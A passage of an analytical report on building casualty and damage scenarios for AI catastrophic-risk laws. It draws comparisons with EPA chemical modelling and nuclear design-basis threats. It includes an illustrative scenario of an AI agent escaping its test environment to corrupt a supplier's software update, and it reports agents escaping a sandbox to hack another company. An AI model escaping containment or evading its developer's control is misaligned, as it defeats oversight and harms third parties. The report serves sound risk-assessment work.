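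Suppose the nearest house is three miles away. Under EPA's table, the tank doesn't qualify for Program 1, but under either of the other models it could. The rule lets operators choose among recognised models, so a company could reduce its duties without changing anything at the plant. The choice of model affects a population count even more, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. If the area had 1,000 people per square mile, about 41,000 people would live within 3.6 miles and about 15,000 within 2.2.

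### The circle and the casualties at Graniteville

Operators must also report how many people live within the endpoint distance of the release. This count can differ greatly from the number of casualties, as a real chlorine accident shows.

At about 2:39 a.m. on 6 January 2005, a wrongly set switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, sent a freight train onto a side track, where it hit a parked train. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192* (2005), three chlorine tank cars derailed and the crash broke open one of them, which was carrying 90 tons of chlorine.

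The Risk Management Program doesn't cover trains in transit, but it would cover a plant that stored chlorine in the same tank car. EPA's worst case for that plant would be a release of 180,000 pounds over 10 minutes, or 18,000 pounds a minute. The nearest row of its chlorine table gives a distance of 14 miles in built-up or wooded areas and more than 25 miles in open areas. A 25-mile circle centred on Graniteville would include downtown Augusta, Georgia.

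The NTSB recorded nine deaths from inhaling chlorine. About 554 people with breathing difficulties went to local hospitals, which admitted 75 of them. Officials evacuated about 5,400 people from within a mile of the wreck, or about 600 for every death. That area is much smaller than EPA's circle.

The nine deaths alone fall far short of the state AI laws' casualty threshold. If every hospital admission counted as a serious injury, the casualty total would be 84, enough to pass the threshold. Total damages exceeded $6.9 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold.

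The victims were close to the wreck. ASPR TRACIE's *The Effect of Chemical Incidents on Hospitals* quotes the NTSB's finding that six of them worked for Avondale Mills, the local textile company. The others were the train's engineer, a truck driver and one person in a house. An article from the train crews' union BLET reports that eight died within the first hour, most of them in the first minutes, and that they had lived or worked near a low-lying creek. Chlorine is heavier than air and collects in low ground. *Detailed Numerical Simulation of the Graniteville Train Collision*, by scientists at the Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear complex, reports that a dense-gas model of the release agreed with the pattern of deaths in the immediate area.

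A plant's circle includes many people whom a single release would not reach, because the circle covers every direction in which the wind might carry the gas. A plume 30 degrees wide, for example, would cover one-twelfth of the circle. Many of the people in its path would be near the outer edge, where the gas concentration would be barely above the endpoint, and some would be indoors or have time to leave.

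The count can also miss people at risk. EPA requires a count of residents, with factories, schools and offices noted separately. At Graniteville only one of the nine victims was in a house, because the mills were running a night shift.

People debating chemical security often cite the number of plants with more than a million people in range, meaning people who live where a worst-case release could reach if the wind blew their way. If the plume were 30 degrees wide and the population evenly spread, about 83,000 of every million would be in its path, and only some of those would breathe enough gas to suffer serious harm. The figure is sometimes cited as though each plant could kill a million people.

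If an AI developer measured scenarios by exposed population, almost every chemical scenario would count as catastrophic. At 1,000 people per square mile, a circle with a radius of 0.13 miles holds more than 50 residents. To compare a scenario with the statutory threshold, the developer also needs a casualty model to estimate how much of the chemical people would breathe and what that dose would do to them.

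### Why EPA kept both scenarios

Critics usually say that the worst case overstates the danger. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog, compared EPA's distances for chlorine with those in Pamphlet 74, guidance from the Chlorine Institute, an industry body. For a 90-ton release, the revised pamphlet gives 1,765 feet, about a third of a mile, as the distance to a concentration of three parts per million. EPA's software gives more than 25 miles. *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling* (Hall and Johnson, 2020) lists EPA's chlorine endpoint as 0.0087 milligrams per litre, which is about the same concentration.

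Chlorine producers have an interest in short distance estimates, and an earlier edition of the same pamphlet gave about 42 miles. The Graniteville deaths can't show which estimate is right, because the endpoint marks serious injury and people die closer to the release. But if estimates for one well-studied gas can differ by a factor of 75, an assessor should be very cautious about a single casualty figure for an AI-assisted attack.

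EPA accepts much of the criticism. In its guidance, it says the worst-case method will usually overestimate the effects, although unusual weather or very high pressure in a tank could make the actual effects worse than predicted. It considers results beyond about six to ten miles very uncertain, because there is almost no experimental or accident data at those distances to check them against. The assumed weather is also rare and unlikely to last, but it would have to hold for more than seven hours for air moving at 1.5 metres per second to travel 25 miles.

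EPA therefore urges communities and companies not to rely on worst-case results in emergency planning, and says alternative scenarios are likely to be a more reasonable basis. A fire department can rehearse for a burst hose and a cloud that crosses two streets, but it can do little to prepare to evacuate everyone within 25 miles.

EPA still wants the worst case because it makes plants comparable. If every operator uses the same release time and weather, local officials can see which sites could cause harm farthest away and prioritize them, even if none of the distances is accurate. Alternative releases can't be compared this way because each operator chooses its own accident.

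Publishing the results as a searchable list of dangerous plants might also have helped terrorists choose targets. Officials were still debating public access when the National Safety Council published *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* in May 1999. Congress restricted access a few months later, and the government set up reading rooms where people could consult the scenarios on paper. The restrictions protect sites from attackers but make it harder for residents and researchers to check a company's work. AI developers face the same conflict, because a detailed account of how a model could help with a mass poisoning might help someone carry one out.

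### The rule after 2024

Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) describes how the Obama administration added accident-prevention duties to the Risk Management Program in 2017, the first Trump administration removed many of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded them in 2024. The 2024 amendments include independent audits, investigations into the root causes of accidents and analyses of safer technology. Operators have until May 2027 to comply with most of them.

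In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to revise the 2024 amendments. The revisions were still only proposed on 7 August, when the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said they covered 14 substantive issues. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) opposes several of the changes. EPA had cited a fall in accidents between 2014 and 2023 as evidence that existing prevention programmes were enough. The group replies that 335 reportable accidents still had offsite effects in those years.

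The rules for the two scenarios have changed much less than the duties around them. According to the June 2026 eCFR, the section on worst-case releases was last amended in 1999, and the section on alternative releases has no listed amendments since 1996.

### What an AI rule could copy

The most useful idea for AI in EPA's rules is that the regulator sets assumptions companies would otherwise choose for themselves. An AI regulator could specify the attacker's training, budget and time, and require every developer to use them in one severe scenario. The results would be comparable, though they might all be wrong by a similar factor. Developers could then write a second, more likely scenario and explain why they chose it.

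The distinction between passive and active safeguards would also apply quite well to AI. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a team that bans suspicious accounts, is an active safeguard because it has to keep operating. Neither would protect the stolen copy in a scenario that begins with thieves copying the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to a passive safeguard because its effects remain in the copy, although the thieves might train the missing knowledge back in. EPA's condition that a safeguard must survive the event that starts the scenario would need little change to fit an AI rule.

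An AI rule could also borrow the chemical rules' trigger for revising an analysis. Chemical operators must normally review their analyses every five years, but must redo them within six months if a change at the site could reasonably be expected to double or halve the distance to the endpoint. Five years would be far too long for AI, so a developer could instead redo its estimate whenever a new model or tool might double the expected casualties or the chance of passing the threshold.

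The worst-case calculation would be much harder to copy for AI. A tank holds a known weight of gas, which limits what can escape, and scientists have measured how gases spread and what concentrations harm people. A model has no comparable limit on how many attackers it can advise, and the harm depends on what they manage to do with the advice. Some chemical processes qualify for Program 1 because even their worst-case release would not reach the nearest house, but no obvious calculation would give the same assurance about a capable AI model.

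EPA's scenarios also concern accidents, so it is reasonable to assume that only one tank fails and that nobody deliberately interferes with the operator's safeguards. An attacker could open several tanks, wait for a crowd and a suitable wind, and try again after a failure. Passive safeguards such as earth banks offer less assurance against an attacker, who can look for ways around them. The same problem arises in scenarios where a model evades its developer's control, because the model itself might work against the safeguards.

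## Writing a scenario that can be compared with the threshold

EPA's worst-case scenario starts with a tank of known size and ends with a distance. No regulator has specified where an AI scenario starts or what it should end with, so the developer has to write the whole chain of events. The scenario often begins with a general worry, such as that a model could help hackers cause chaos, which may well be true but is too vague to compare with a $1 billion threshold. A usable scenario ends with a figure in the statute's own units, which are the number of people killed or seriously injured, or the dollar value of property damaged or lost, in a single incident.

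### The parts of a scenario

Here is one way to turn the worry about hacking into a scenario. All its details and figures are illustrative.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acts | An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools) that its developer is testing |
| What the model does | Leaves the test environment and attacks a company that supplies accounting software |
| Kind of conduct under the statute | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control |
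| Steps in between | The agent breaks into the supplier and corrupts a software update, which customers then install |
| Who or what is exposed | The financial records of 400 business customers |
| What defenders do | The supplier may catch the bad update, and customers may restore their records from backups |
| Final harm | If both defences fail, an average loss of $4 million per customer, or $1.6 billion |

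If the conduct fits none of the statute's three kinds, the assessor can stop. When a human attacker uses the model, the first row must also include the attacker's skill.

The number of customers exposed limits the total harm. If the supplier had only 200 customers and each lost $4 million, the total would be $800 million, and the scenario could pass the threshold only if each customer lost more. A scenario that leaves out the defenders is a worst case, perhaps without its author meaning it to be. The steps in between also affect whether the harm comes from one incident. A single corrupted update that reaches 400 companies is probably one incident, while 400 separate break-ins over a year might not be.

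### Which scenarios belong on the list

California's definition covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer has to write scenarios only for those. In negligence law, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events was not. By that test, a developer should consider that an agent might attack a software supplier, but needn't guess which one.

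Warnings from experts and officials are one source of evidence. The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, so a developer would have difficulty claiming that nobody had raised them.

A scenario can also draw on earlier incidents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic reported in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and demand ransoms within a month. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

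The developer's own tests also matter, because they show what it knew. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had finished it, but two released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. A developer could perhaps have called an unaided takeover of a company network speculative in 2025, but not after seeing those results.

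### The California suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is now part of a court case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated environment during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, in one of several such incidents that summer. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

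Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. His argument doesn't depend on any estimate of probability. If a court applied the same reasoning to SB 53, a developer that knew its model was capable of an attack might have to put that attack on its list, even if it hadn't noticed the weakness that would let the attack happen.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it's a weak answer on foreseeability, at least if the labs had identified the challenge before July. Almost any accident looks predictable afterwards, but a developer that dates its scenario list and keeps the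 supporting evidence can show what it had reason to expect when it made its decisions.

The case is undecided, and it may never settle what "foreseeable" means in SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and says OpenAI created a public nuisance, a danger or interference that affects the public at large. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in can also be foreseeable without a catastrophe being foreseeable, so an assessor who starts a scenario with the July attack would still have to explain how a similar break-in could lead to harm on that scale.

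### Familiar and unfamiliar threats

A list based only on past incidents will miss new kinds of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, combines types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible combinations in its cyber example. It then keeps a small set, favouring attacks that have been common in the past. The paper acknowledges that this could exclude novel scenarios, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program, but argues that these are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

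That defence is reasonable for estimating total losses, since common attacks probably account for most of them. It is much weaker under SB 53, because only very large single incidents count, and these are more likely to come from the unusual attacks that the selection leaves out.

Jackson and colleagues say that AI companies' own capability thresholds have the opposite fault and focus too much on novel attacks. A company watching for a fully automated break-in at a well-defended network might overlook how much AI is improving ordinary phishing. They recommend breaking each threat into parts, such as the quality of a malicious program, and tracking those parts across several scenarios.

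*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. An assessor starts with the AI system instead of past attacks, asks what harm each of its capabilities, its knowledge and its access could lead to, and traces the path to that harm. This should turn up more unfamiliar scenarios, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number.

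Wisakanto and colleagues then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, many of which cover a tenfold range or more. When evidence is thin, a precise figure would suggest too much certainty, but a broad band can leave it unclear whether a scenario meets a threshold. If a band ran from 10 to 100 deaths, for example, a scenario in that band could be above or below a threshold of 50.

### Working out the chance of the worst ending

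An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever things could go differently. In the software example, the starting event is the agent's attack on the supplier. Suppose the agent breaks in 20% of the time, the supplier misses the corrupted update 25% of the time and the customers' backups fail 40% of the time. Multiplying along each branch gives four endings:

| Ending | Probability | Loss |
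|---|---|---|
| The break-in fails | 80% | None |
| The supplier catches the update | 20% × 75% = 15% | $20 million |
| Customers install the update, but their backups work | 20% × 25% × 60% = 3% | $300 million |
| The backups also fail | 20% × 25% × 40% = 2% | $1.6 billion |

Only the last ending passes the $1 billion threshold, so the exceedance probability is 2% per attack.

The calculation works only if the percentage for each step describes attacks that have already reached that step. Analysts can easily go wrong by using an average over all attacks instead. A very capable agent is more likely to succeed at every step, so the agents that break in are better than average at the steps that follow.

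A Bayesian network can represent this kind of link. It is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables influence which others. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. In the example, the analyst could add a node for the agent's hacking ability, with arrows to all three steps. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the agent is highly capable:

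| Step | Highly capable agent | Less capable agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks in | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Supplier misses the update | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| Backups fail | 70% | 30% | 40% |

The averages match the figures in the tree. But a highly capable agent completes all three steps about 19% of the time, and a less capable one about 0.45% of the time. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives an overall chance of about 5%, more than two and a half times the tree's estimate. A tree could give the same result, but the analyst would have to enter 40% for the second step and 64% for the third.

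The network also makes it easier to use new evidence. If tests show that the agent is highly capable, the analyst sets that node to 100%, and the chance of a $1.6 billion loss rises to about 19% per attack. If the analyst learns only that the agent has broken in somewhere, the chance that it is highly capable rises from 25% to 62.5%.

Jackson and colleagues suggest combining expert opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of trials. For example, an analyst might treat an expert's guess of 20% as two successes in ten imaginary trials. If ten real trials then produced six successes, the combined estimate would be eight out of 20, or 40%.

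### How detail can make a risk disappear

Splitting a chain into more steps makes it easier to check, but it can also make the harm look much less likely than it is. A chain of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about 35% of the time. Splitting each step into three and giving every new step a 90% chance too lowers the figure to about 4%, even though the attack is the same. To keep the figure at 35%, each smaller step would need a probability of about 96.5%.

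A detailed chain also tends to describe only one route, but a real attacker who fails could try another. If a network has two independent ways in, each with a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries both has a 51% chance of getting in. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack also have several possible routes, so an assessor who treats such a stage as a single route will understate the risk.

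SaferAI's method therefore stops splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. It also keeps a step whole if splitting it would omit too many of the ways an attacker might succeed. The calculations still assume that the model includes every route. Murray and colleagues mention a standard correction for missing routes, called a leak term, but set it to zero for simplicity.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

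Researchers have made more progress on AI-enabled cyberattacks than on most other AI risks, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models for risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) applies its method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. In each, it multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. It splits the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics, and connects everything in a Bayesian network.

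Past cases and published statistics supplied the figures for attacks without AI. For attacks with AI, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to give estimates, and nine accepted. The specialists were shown tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two public tests of hacking ability. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could solve and estimated how likely an attacker using that system would be to complete a given step. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true figure lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way to collect expert judgements in rounds.

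One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each specialist. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

AI systems available in late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state, for two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original figures, which removed some of the very large losses that had raised the average. The second reason is a concern for anyone applying the statutory threshold, because the threshold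 concerns those very large losses.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted far larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The human estimates weren't always reliable either. One specialist's figure for AI-assisted attacks was only a third of the figure without AI, which the specialist had apparently overlooked. But in a small test of the review process, SaferAI sent a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, though, in a field where he could compare the figures with past attacks.

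Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, and they treat each step as a complete success or failure. They also don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although an easier attack would probably attract more people.

A bigger problem for SB 53 is that the distributions show how unsure the experts are about average yearly losses, not how much damage a single attack could do. Murray and colleagues recognise that officials may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

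### Comparing yearly losses with a single incident

Anterola and colleagues adapted SaferAI's method and compared the result with SB 53's $1 billion threshold. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

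That is almost 68 times the statutory figure, but it is a yearly total for many incidents, so it doesn't mean that the model could cause a single $1 billion incident. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, which cause many small losses. A total of $68 billion could consist of 68,000 frauds of $1 million each. Anterola and colleagues also distinguish total losses from the loss in a single incident, and they use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Excluding the common attacks leaves $18.25 billion, which is still a yearly total for many incidents.

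The inputs are less reliable than the decimal places imply. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack themselves and adjusted them to add up to $500 billion. They also treated the types as separate, although passwords stolen in one attack can be used in another. For biology, they found too little evidence to estimate expected casualties.

An assessor applying SB 53 would need the distribution of losses from a single incident, to see how much of it is above $1 billion. The event tree for the software supplier is a very small version of such a distribution. Each of its endings is one incident with its own loss, so adding up a year's attacks can't push the scenario over the threshold.

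### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more guidance on method than the American state laws do. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and names four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

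Companies that sign the chapter commit to writing a suitable number of suitably detailed scenarios for each serious risk they identify. They must then model how the risk could lead to harm, using at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate its probability and severity. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a score or a position on a grid, and can be in words instead of numbers.

The code sets no number of casualties or dollars at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Companies define their own levels of risk and explain which ones they would accept. A scenario that ends with a rating of "severe" could satisfy the code but would be of little use under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. A company subject to both the code and those laws can use the same scenario if it follows the chain of events to a number of casualties or dollars for each outcome.

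## Deciding how skilled the assumed attacker is

When a scenario involves someone misusing a model, its casualty estimate depends heavily on who that person is. With help from the same model, a lone amateur might hurt ten people and an experienced group 500, so the choice of attacker can determine whether an assessor finds a catastrophe or nothing above the statutory threshold. SB 53 doesn't say which attacker to assume, so the developer has to choose. The statute's phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the help the model gives, not the person who receives it.

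### Tiers of attacker

One way to make the choice explicit is to sort attackers into tiers by skill, money, time and access. Access covers whatever an attacker has at the start, such as a job inside the target organisation or the legal protection of a government. The research organisation RAND has published a scale of this kind, with five "operational capacity" levels. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use it again:

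| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Access and support | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | Many professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
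| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | A few top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND designed the levels to describe people trying to steal AI secrets. To use them for a biological or chemical scenario, an assessor would have to rate attackers on their expertise in the relevant science instead of information security, and also on their access to a laboratory.

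The third level would also need splitting. It combines insiders and criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although an insider may have far less money and skill. In a biological scenario, a scientist who already works in a suitable laboratory is a very different attacker from a ten-person gang that would have to build one.

Assuming a low skill level doesn't rule out every serious attack. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, mainly because these methods exploit defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords.

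### Novices and skilled groups compared

Suppose, for illustration, that novices attempt some kind of attack 20 times a year and skilled groups attempt it once every two years.

| | Novices | Skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 5% |
| Casualties per success | 10 | 500 |
| Chance of a success in a given year | About 2% | 2.5% |
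| Chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties | None | 2.5% |
| Expected casualties per year | 0.2 | 12.5 |

Novices and skilled groups would succeed about equally often, so success rates alone would not show that only the skilled groups can pass the threshold of 50 casualties. Novices could succeed every week without passing it, because each attack would be a separate incident with ten casualties.

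Casualties would vary from one attack to the next. If 10 and 500 were the medians for novices and skilled groups, and the spread matched that of the earlier chemical attack, about 14% of successful novice attacks and 94% of successful skilled attacks would cause more than 50 casualties. The yearly chance of passing the threshold would then be about 0.28% for novices and 2.3% for skilled groups. The novices' chance would no longer be zero, but the choice of attacker would still change the result by a factor of eight.

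### Whom a model helps most

A novice lacks most of the knowledge an attack requires, so a model has many gaps to fill. A skilled group has fewer gaps, but filling one can matter more because the group would do so much harm if it succeeded.

Suppose a model raises the novices' chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the skilled groups' chance by half, from 5% to 7.5%. Expected casualties per year rise by 1.8 from the novices' attacks, from 0.2 to 2, and by 6.25 from the skilled groups' attacks, from 12.5 to 18.75. The novices' chance of success grows far more in relative terms, but helping the skilled groups adds more than three times as many expected casualties. It also raises the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties from 2.5% to 3.75%, while the novices' chance of causing one stays at zero.

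This result depends on the model not changing the size of each attack. If the model also enabled novices to cause 60 casualties per successful attack instead of 10, their chance of passing the threshold in a given year would rise from zero to about 18%, almost five times that of the skilled groups. A test that measures only whether novices can finish a task would miss this change, so testers also need to assess how much harm the finished work could do.

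### How many people would try

The number of attempts depends on how many people could carry out an attack and what share of them want to, so a skilled person who doesn't want to hurt anyone adds nothing to the risk.

Imagine that 1,000 people in the world can carry out a certain attack, and that one in 100,000 of them would try it in a given year. That makes 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. If a model gave 100,000 people the same ability and they were equally likely to try, there would be one attempt a year. The chance that any single attempt succeeds hasn't changed, but the expected harm is 100 times greater. (These figures are illustrative too.)

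The least reliable assumption is that experts and newly able people are equally likely to try an attack. Years of scientific training might filter out some impulsive or violent people, which would make the newly able more dangerous on average than the experts. A state with thousands of capable scientists might be less likely to attack than a small extremist group, because it would fear retaliation. More people would probably also try an attack if it were easier. An assessor should therefore list the number of capable people separately from the share who would try.

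### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic assumes a different attacker for each of its two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For CB-1, the attackers have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and want to make and use a known kind of weapon. For CB-2, they are a well-resourced team developing a new kind. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

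In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the model could probably materially increase an expert team's chance of developing a novel biological weapon.

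Both conclusions can be true, because CB-2 requires the model to replace a specialist. A team might benefit greatly from a model that speeds up its work but still need the specialist. A model could plausibly raise the skilled groups' chance of success from 5% to 7.5%, as in the illustrative comparison, without meeting Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic said it was much less clear whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 than it had been for earlier models. The strongest piece of evidence that it had came from a planning exercise about protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that expert graders thought would have taken 40 to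 95 working days without AI. But all six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

The main evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new and often carried out flawed plans even after identifying the flaws. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used it to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in practice whether the model's biological designs would work.

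In the chemical tests, users with more expertise got more out of the model, though people without specialist expertise also did better with it than with the internet alone. But the trial compared seven chemists with doctorates who used the model to three who had only the internet, so even the "non-experts" seem to have had much more training than the attacker in CB-1.

Anthropic also thought that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. Overall, it rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models and with significant uncertainty.

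CB-2 is arguably too narrow. SB 53 doesn't require that a weapon be new or that the model replace a specialist, so a model below CB-2 could still pose a catastrophic risk under the statute. But if any useful help to an expert team were enough to reach CB-2, many earlier models would probably have reached it too, and Anthropic could no longer use it to decide when to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic did add new filters on advanced biology to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, although it judged that the underlying model hadn't reached CB-2.

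Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. It described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 as "limited" for attackers who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. This isn't directly comparable to the "significant" uplift from Mythos 5, because the Mythos warning concerns well-resourced attackers.

### The nuclear industry's design-basis threat

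American nuclear regulators, rather than plant owners, define the attacker that a plant must be able to defend against, which they call the design-basis threat. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die. They may attack in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from someone inside the plant. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and a cyberattack. Every owner has to plan for this same attacker but writes a security plan for its own site.

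The assumed number of attackers is in restricted documents, not in the rule, because it would help someone plan an attack. The assumed threat was much smaller in the 1990s. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it consisted of three attackers and one insider who could supply information but not join in.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the threat that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that staff studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks, including the few very large ones, and considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or practised. The NRC then set the threat at the largest force it thought private guards could reasonably be expected to resist. It did not intend to describe a worst case, since there is no limit to the attacks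 people can imagine.

Many members of the public thought this left out too much. Several argued that plants should be ready for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that the government's terrorism report for that year had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, though the FBI had counted them as one act by four teams. SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident, so an assessor would face a similar problem in deciding whether coordinated attacks are one incident or several.

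The larger dispute was over attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 comments on the NRC's proposal asked it to consider steel barriers around reactors, or something similar, to stop aircraft. The NRC rejected the barriers because it had already ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash and believed those measures were enough. It also declined to make owners responsible for active defence against aircraft, which requires military weapons and is the job of other federal agencies. Some critics suspected that the emphasis on private guards was meant to limit costs, but the NRC denied this. It also refused to draw a firm line between owners' duties and the government's, saying that guards would still respond to an attacker beyond the design-basis threat, though less effectively.

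The argument continued in June 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced plans in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* to rewrite its security rules around "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plans would let owners dramatically weaken their defences. The NRC has also proposed dropping a rule that requires designers of new reactors to show that their plants could survive being hit by a large airliner. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the agency concluded that the added safety wouldn't justify the cost.

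A similar rule for AI would stop developers from choosing a conveniently weak attacker. But the NRC's test would be a poor one to copy, because it depends on what guards can resist. A developer that used it might leave out a state that steals its model because the developer couldn't stop the theft. That might be a fair way to divide responsibility between a company and a government, but it doesn't change how many people the state could harm. Under SB 53, developers assess the risk itself, including the risk from storing a model, and being unable to prevent a theft doesn't reduce that risk.

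### Which attacker to assume

People who favor assuming a novice attacker usually argue that novices are by far the largest group and that a model could change their abilities the most. Novices are also the easiest to study, because researchers can recruit volunteers with little training, as one laboratory trial has done. But a developer that tests only novices may approve a model that makes skilled groups much more dangerous.

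If an assessor can study only one attacker, a moderately resourced group, roughly OC3, is probably the best choice. Such a group can often cause more than 50 casualties but may still lack some expertise that a model could supply. These groups are rare, though, so analysts have few past cases to learn from, and testers can imitate one only by assembling volunteers with the right backgrounds for a short exercise.

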